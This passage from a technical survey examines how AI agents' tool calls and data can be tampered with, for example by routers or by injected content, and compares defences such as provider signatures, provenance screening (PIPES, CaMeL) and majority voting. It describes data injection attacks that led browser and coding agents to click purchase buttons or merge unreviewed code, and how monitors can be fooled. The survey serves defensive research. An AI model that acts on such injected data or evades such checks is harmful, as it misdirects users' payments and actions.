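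A router could also remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign. The shim therefore needs to know beforehand which providers sign and with which keys. This information can come directly from the provider or be included when the shim is installed, but it can't come through the router. If the router's operator also supplies the shim, the signatures provide no protection.

Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered responses to coding tasks, and sign-c rejected all of them. In another test, it accepted all 694 unaltered responses, which is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. Sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with 17.8 seconds for the model's response.

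On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, sign-c reduced the attack success rate from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without attacks, presumably because a rejected response can leave a task unfinished.

The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a router could still give the user a false summary. An agent that runs code embedded in its text would need a wider contract. A router can also read everything unless the company uses sign-c's optional encryption, which hides the message body but leaves fields such as the model's name readable.

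Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves because providers were not signing tool calls in May 2026. Sign-c requires someone beyond the router to sign, which in practice means the provider, although Luo and colleagues describe it as something a user could adopt alone.

### Streaming and translation

Providers often send a response in small pieces, or *chunks*, as the model produces it. A signature on the whole response arrives last, when an agent may already have acted on an early tool call. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes to link the chunks in a chain of hashes. In simplified form,

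chain₀ = *H*(request)

chain*ᵢ* = *H*(chain*ᵢ*₋₁, chunk*ᵢ*)

The provider signs the last value. If a router removes, changes or reorders a chunk, every later value changes, and the final signature no longer matches. The provider can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, so the client can verify the beginning of a response before the rest arrives. Waiting for a checkpoint before running a tool call slows an agent only slightly.

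Checkpoints are useless if the router has changed how the response is divided, because the client can't reproduce the same chain. Guan proposes signed receipts for this case. The provider signs a hash of the original response, and each router that rewrites it signs a statement linking the hash of what it received to the hash of what it sent. The client has to wait for the end of the response before checking that the receipts connect.

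A receipt shows who changed a response, but Guan acknowledges that it does not prove the change was correct. A router could translate the payment order, replace A with B, and sign a valid receipt. The client usually can't see the original to compare. Receipts are therefore useful for holding a known company responsible afterwards, but they offer little protection against an anonymous reseller, whom the client has no reason to trust as a signer.

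Sign-c might survive translation without receipts, since its standard form is meant to cover both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats. But Luo and colleagues tested only changes in spacing and field order, not reassembled streams or translation between providers. For example, a router that gave each tool call a new identifier would break the signature, because the contract includes the identifier. AEGIS doesn't have this difficulty with streams, because TLS protects each chunk as it arrives and the relay passes on the end-of-response marker only when the provider has sent it.

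### Signatures on reasoning content

Anthropic and Google already attach what they call a signature to parts of their models' responses, but for a different purpose. Their models can produce reasoning before answering, and the providers do not show it in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the signature field contains an encrypted copy of this reasoning. The client returns the field unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the field lets the API verify that Claude generated the reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, says the contents appear to be *authenticated* ciphertext, which is encrypted data that the key holder can check for changes.

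The provider holds that key, so the payment client cannot use the field to check an order. If the router changes account A to B and leaves the signature unchanged, the client pays B before the provider receives anything back.

The provider might not notice the change later either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models, the API also checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are the same as when the model produced it. This check would not cover the altered order, which comes after the reasoning that led to it. When the model next produces reasoning, the altered order is already part of the conversation and will match from then on. The check would catch a router that altered an earlier message in one request and forwarded the true version in the next, but a router can easily avoid this by sending the same altered version each time.

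Anthropic says the check is meant to hinder *distillation*, the training of another model on Claude's output. Users could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. The check therefore mainly protects Anthropic from its customers. A related rule also gives customers some protection. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a leaked transcript does not expose what the reasoning contains.

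Google's rules for Gemini 3 are looser in some respects. The API rejects a request if a tool call from the current turn has lost its signature, but when the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google also documents placeholder values that skip the check, for conversations that developers transfer from another model. These exceptions are reasonable for a field that preserves reasoning, but they would be serious flaws in a field meant to stop a router from adding a second payment order.

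These fields can also cause problems for honest routers. In January 2026, signatures from one platform failed on another, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API and the Claude services of Amazon and Google. A router that switched platforms mid-conversation would have mixed traffic in this way. Under the account rule, a router that spreads one conversation over several unlinked accounts also loses the reasoning, which makes the next response slower and more expensive.

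Still, providers can already attach a cryptographic value to responses at scale, including streamed ones. Anthropic sends its signature just before each block of reasoning ends. A provider could likewise send a signature on a tool call just before the call ends, so the client would have it before it could run the call. Providers would mainly need to add a signing key whose public half clients can obtain, as sign-c and AEX both propose.

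### Choosing between attestation, signatures and a direct connection

The simplest alternative is to bypass the router and connect to the provider directly, so that a single TLS connection covers the whole path.

| | Attested router | Provider-signed tool calls | Direct connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the client can verify | A known relay program carried the data, and the host could not alter it | The provider's signer issued this tool call in answer to this request | The response came unaltered from the provider's address |
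| Who can read the data in transit | The enclave | The router, unless the message body is encrypted | Nobody |
| Who must adopt it | The router's operator and the client | The provider and the client | The client |
| Measured delay | 5.7 ms for a small request | 2.97 ms | None added |
| Other costs | Code review for each new relay version, and no format translation | Key management, and rejected responses if a router reformats in an unexpected way | Separate accounts, and no pooled pricing or automatic switching |

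The two delays are not directly comparable because AEGIS's 5.7 milliseconds include relaying the request, while the figure for sign-c covers only encryption, signing and checking.

A company that pays invoices should connect directly if the provider will accept it as a customer. Accounts with two or three providers cost little compared with one misdirected payment, and the company can still translate formats with software on its own machines. Developers who use routers because a provider does not serve their country cannot connect directly. They could use attestation without the provider's help, but signatures depend on a provider that may not want to make resold access safer.

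An operator who intends to alter tool calls will not install AEGIS, so attestation protects developers only if they refuse to use unattested routers. Developers who buy the cheapest access through a chain of resellers may find no attested router at that price.

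## Checking whether verified data is believable

A reply from the invoice reader can pass its signature check and still name the wrong account. A fraudster may have given the invoice reader a false invoice, or the invoice reader itself may be malicious, like the signed tool that Aun and colleagues built.

The data is also unprotected after the signature check. The program around the model verifies the signature, discards it and copies the reply into the model's context, the text from which the model works. The program's parser follows fixed rules about where each field in the reply ends, but the model receives one long sequence of word fragments, in which punctuation and line breaks only suggest those boundaries. The model may therefore mistake part of a supplier's comment for the account field, even though every byte arrived as the sender produced it.

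### Outside content that passes for a trusted field

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, turn this misreading into an attack. They divide what a tool returns into trusted data *T*, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data *U*, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address belongs to *T* and the text to *U*. Let *I* be the agent's instructions and *X* the text that an attacker adds to *U*. The attack succeeds if

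model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *X*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *X*, *U*)

which means that the model acts as if the tool had supplied the attacker's text. In ordinary prompt injection, the model treats *X* as part of *I* and abandons the user's task. Here it continues with the user's task but uses false data.

The attacker needs only to post content that the agent will later read, and to know how the agent formats tool results. The agent, the tools and the websites are not malicious or compromised.

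Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions of the attack on real products. In the first, a user asked a browser agent to summarise product reviews. One review imitated a button for loading more reviews but carried the purchase button's internal identifier, so the agent clicked the purchase button. This worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation without saying which element it was about to click. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

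The other two versions worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asked for the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended, and the agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a false record of a review, and the agent merged the change without reading the code. The agents asked for approval before acting, but their explanations repeated the error, so a developer had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

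The researchers also tested six models from these three companies without an agent. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, and in 33.3% to 100% when it came from a web page. In JSON, imitations that any parser would treat as plain text still misled the models, so escaping special characters, the usual remedy, does not work.

A third test used GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo, with 108 data injection attacks and several existing defences.

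| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier searches incoming content for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A planner fixes the steps, and separate agents carry them out | 40.7% |
| Random field names | The agent's software adds an unpredictable suffix to each genuine field name | 28.7% |
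| CaMeL without policies | A model without tools reads outside content for the model that plans | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The system also tracks where values came from and restricts their use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tools the agent may use and with which values | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The system also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Ordinary prompt injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of 935 attacks under any of these configurations, and in 0.2% with no added defence. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned to refuse planted instructions but not to keep fields separate. Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of them to a person but gave the right reason for only one. The result for CaMeL's normal mode is partly due to a bug that dropped the labels from some untrusted values.

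With random field names, the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a list of transactions to be totalled. The model counted the item even though its field names lacked the suffix. A conventional program that added up the parsed records would not have made that mistake.

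### Keeping track of where a value came from

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) try to keep this kind of protection with a smaller loss of completed tasks for agents that operate a screen. Their system first hides all untrusted regions of the page. The model then writes a short program for its next action, which fixes what the agent may ask about the hidden content and how it may use the answers. After the program is written, a separate model reads the content and answers. A customer's review can therefore supply the text that the agent types, but it cannot change which field the agent types it in.

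In runs without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of 400 web tasks, averaged over five runs with each of three current models. An unprotected agent completed 55.12%, and a version of CaMeL for screens completed 13.17%. The security claim rests on the design and a formal argument, which assumes that the system has correctly divided trusted from untrusted content.

Such a division can't keep outside data away from the payment altogether. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool, so an observation determines where an authorised payment goes. With a rule like Secure-CUA's, the invoice could give the payment agent an account number and nothing else. This would stop the invoice from changing the agent's other actions, but the invoice could still name account B.

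*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) is stricter. It treats the output of tools that decode hidden content as untrusted and uses an HMAC to prevent that output from triggering a critical action, without trying to detect an attack. This suits a tool whose output should never lead to a payment, but it would make an invoice reader useless.

Labels that record where a value came from are also easy to lose. According to APEX, they have to survive the model's own summarising and rephrasing. *AGATE* (2026), which judges an action partly by the origin of the material it carries, reports difficulty with rewritten values and with legitimate reuse of content. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes changing the model so that the application supplies the origin of each piece of text as a separate signal. An attacker who could only write text would then have no marker to imitate. Developers who use a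 model through a provider's API can't make that change themselves.

### How PIPES judges an observation

*PIPES*, by three researchers at NVIDIA, describes a system of the same name that screens each tool response before the model reads it. The system considers what each part of the response should contain (its prior) and who controls that part (its provenance). In the main example, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform supplies the ratings, while each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims a rating of 4.9 in its tags, which would put it ahead of the actual highest-rated restaurant, at 4.5.

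The screening has four steps:

1. A program divides the response into units. In a restaurant listing, each field is a unit. In an inbox, each email is one.
2. The program attaches a prior and a source to each unit. For fields with a stable meaning, someone writes these down in advance. For emails and web pages, the prior also depends on the agent's recent history, such as a search for a login code from GitHub.
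3. A language model looks for units that go beyond their role or contradict a more authoritative source. The false tags do both.
4. The agent's software removes those units, adds a warning, blocks the response or asks a person. In the experiments, it removed the whole unit.

An untrusted source alone is not a reason to remove data. A harsh review or an odd description can stay as long as it functions only as a review or description.

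The researchers let an attacking model rewrite one component of a response up to ten times. After each failure, the attacker could read the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts, which makes this a harder test than one with fixed attacks. The table gives averages over six sets of tasks for two agents, one running on Gemma 4 31B and the other on GPT-5.6 Luna. The task score measures how well the agents do ordinary work without attacks.

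| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Task score, Gemma | Attack success, Luna | Task score, Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes planted instructions | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

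PIPES did not lower the average task score for either agent. Its largest loss in any set was five points, which is one task in a set of only 20. The small average gains could also be due to chance. PIPES needs an extra language model call for each response it screens.

The choice of attacks limits what the 2.3% means. For the three larger sets, which supplied 135 of the 195 attacks, the researchers used only free-text fields that an outsider controls. They also discarded any attack that an ordinary value in the same field could have caused, which would exclude a false account number in an invoice's account field. The results show that PIPES is good at stopping a source from making claims outside its role, but not how it handles a source that lies within its role. *PIPES* acknowledges that a false value can pass if it fits the prior, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more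 authoritative.

It is also unclear how well PIPES would withstand agent data injection. A conventional program finds the true boundaries between units, which should help. But the model that judges a listing receives the raw response as text, so it might misread a field the same way the agent does. Neither paper reports testing this combination.

### Attention patterns in messages between agents

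A message between agents may be a few paragraphs of free text, with no fields whose likely values could be specified in advance. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) look for signs of a bad message inside a language model that reads it. Several of them had also worked on the Agent-in-the-Middle attack.

When a language model processes text, it gives each earlier word fragment a weight, called *attention*. It calculates many sets of weights in parallel, and the part of the model that produces one set is a *head*. Llama 3.1 8B, which does the checking here, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For a message of *n* fragments, let α₁ to α*ₙ* be the weights that one head gives them. The system combines these into a single number,

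(α₁ × α₂ × … × α*ₙ*)^(1/*n*)

and averages it over the layers, so that 32 numbers describe the message. Six simple classifiers then use these numbers to estimate how likely the message is to be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The researchers trained the classifiers on examples that each had one of these faults. The system blocks a message if any of the six estimates exceeds its threshold.

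The classifier for false statements was the weakest. At its threshold, it caught 91% of the false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. When its estimate falls in an uncertain range, another model checks the claim with Google Search.

He, Dai and colleagues tested the version of Agent-in-the-Middle that tries to make a team refuse its task, using four sets of questions and three team structures. The system reduced the attack's success rate from 73.5–94.6% to 14.1–24.8%. It can also remove an agent after flagging more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions. With this rule, the success rate fell to 0.8–2.5%.

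A refusal is out of place in a conversation about a physics problem, so this is probably one of the easier attacks to spot. The researchers did not test the version that aims at a chosen wrong answer. They did test NetSafe, an attack that spreads false information and is more like the altered invoice. NetSafe raised the teams' error rate by 13 to 40 percentage points without the defence and by about 3 to 11 points with it.

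The system flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when there was no attack. If it flags 8% of legitimate messages independently, a team that exchanges ten of them will lose at least one about 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). The paper reports a loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks of under 2%, but its results show the error rate rising by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Checking a message took 0.41 seconds on average, while using a language model to judge it took 11.71 seconds and detected fewer attacks.

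He, Dai and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the system but do not test it against any. They consider it unrealistic that an attacker could practise against it, because it runs inside their own software. However, the checking model is public and they have released their code and training data, which weakens this argument.

The rule for removing agents also works better against a dishonest agent than against an on-path attacker. If an attacker alters an honest agent's messages in transit, the altered messages count against that agent and the system expels it. Signing messages would prevent this, because an altered message would fail its signature check before it could count against the sender.

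### When the attacker can forge the labels too

Each of these defences assumes an attacker with limited access and depends on something that this attacker cannot change.

| Defence | What the attacker controls | What has to remain honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random field names | Content that outsiders can post | The tool and the channel |
| Secure-CUA (by design, without attack tests) | Regions marked as untrusted | The marking and all trusted regions |
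| PIPES | One component of a response | The other components and the source labels |
| Attention-based checks | Messages from one to three of four agents | The task description and agent profile used for comparison |

An on-path attacker who can rewrite a whole tool response breaks the first three assumptions at once. In the restaurant example, this attacker can write 4.9 directly in the platform's own rating field, without needing the tags. PIPES checks that the rating is a valid number and then uses it as trusted evidence to check the other fields. A truthful description that mentioned the original rating would contradict this field, so PIPES might remove the accurate text and keep the false rating. In an inbox, the same attacker could change both an email's text and the verified sender that PIPES relies on.

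Random field names fail for a similar reason. The agent's software adds the random suffix when the response arrives, so a value altered in transit still gets a genuine suffix. In Secure-CUA, a false page could present the attacker's text as part of the trusted interface.

A signature that covers both the values and their labels would restore these assumptions against an on-path attacker. A program should verify the signature before it divides the response into units, and should use only signed labels for screening. If the labels come from an unsigned header, the attacker can change the source that PIPES assigns to the signed content without altering the content.

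A dishonest tool can sign false values and false labels together. *PIPES* leaves compromised tools to future work. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, study a tool that behaves well while an agent tries it out and causes harm only when a later call has particular settings. Their defence, VISTA-Guard, looks at the tool's answers to three test calls together with the action that the agent is about to take. They score it as

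100 − 2 × (harmful calls accepted, in %) − 1.5 × (harmless calls rejected, in %)

with a minimum of zero. The best version accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones, for an average score of 84.2. On kinds of cases outside its training data, the score was only 56.9. A good record is therefore weak evidence about a tool's next answer. An invoice reader could report a hundred small invoices correctly and falsify one large one.

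### Independent confirmation and the shared relay

An agent that can't trust its only source needs another one. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no independent way to check their tools. Each agent had to judge whether a claim was true, while a proxy between the agent and its tools replaced some of the ten passages in the search results with false ones. With one false passage, 40.2% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 7.9% without an attack. Three false passages raised the figure to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. These figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to answer.

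The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the genuine passages may not all have answered the question. Even so, the agents did not follow the majority of their sources, so a conventional program should count the answers.

Suppose that at most *f* of the readings are false and that all correct readings agree. With 2*f* + 1 readings, at least *f* + 1 are correct, so the true value has a majority. With only 2*f* readings, the false ones could produce a tie. The payment agent therefore needs three readings to tolerate one false one. It might take the supplier's account number from the invoice, the signed contract and a list of approved suppliers.

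| Case | Invoice | Contract | Supplier list | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | A | A | A | A |
| Attacker on one path | B | A | A | A |
| Attacker on a relay that carries two readings | B | B | A | B |
| Attacker on a relay that carries all three | B | B | B | B |

In the last two cases, the three sources are honest and separate, but their answers share a relay. The vote then makes matters worse in one respect, because the false account number seems to have independent support. If an attacker controls each of three separate paths with a probability of 5%, independently, at least two paths are false about 0.7% of the time:

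3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

If all three readings pass through one relay that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling, the majority is false 5% of the time, the same as with a single reading.

Signing each reading at its source would make a relay shared by the three sources much less dangerous, because the relay could withhold a reading but not change it. If the program requires two matching readings, a relay that withholds two of the three can only prevent the payment.

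Uncompromised sensors rarely agree exactly, so a robot would use the median, the middle value. If two uncompromised sensors report 10.0 and 10.2 metres and a compromised one reports 15.0, the median is 10.2 and the average about 11.7. However large the false reading, the median stays between the two genuine ones. The residual test would also have raised an alarm here, but it doesn't determine which value the robot should use.

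The sources have to be independent, as well as the paths. If the company's supplier list copies account numbers from incoming invoices, a false invoice supplies two of the three votes. Sources can also disagree when no one has tampered with them. When a supplier changes banks, the new invoice shows the new account while the contract and the list still have the old one. A simple majority would send the money to the old account, so any disagreement about an account number should go to a person, who can call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

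If the program compares the three readings before the model runs, a router between the model and the payment client can still change the resulting order. Just before executing an order, the payment client should therefore check its account number against readings that the client itself obtained without going through the model or the router.
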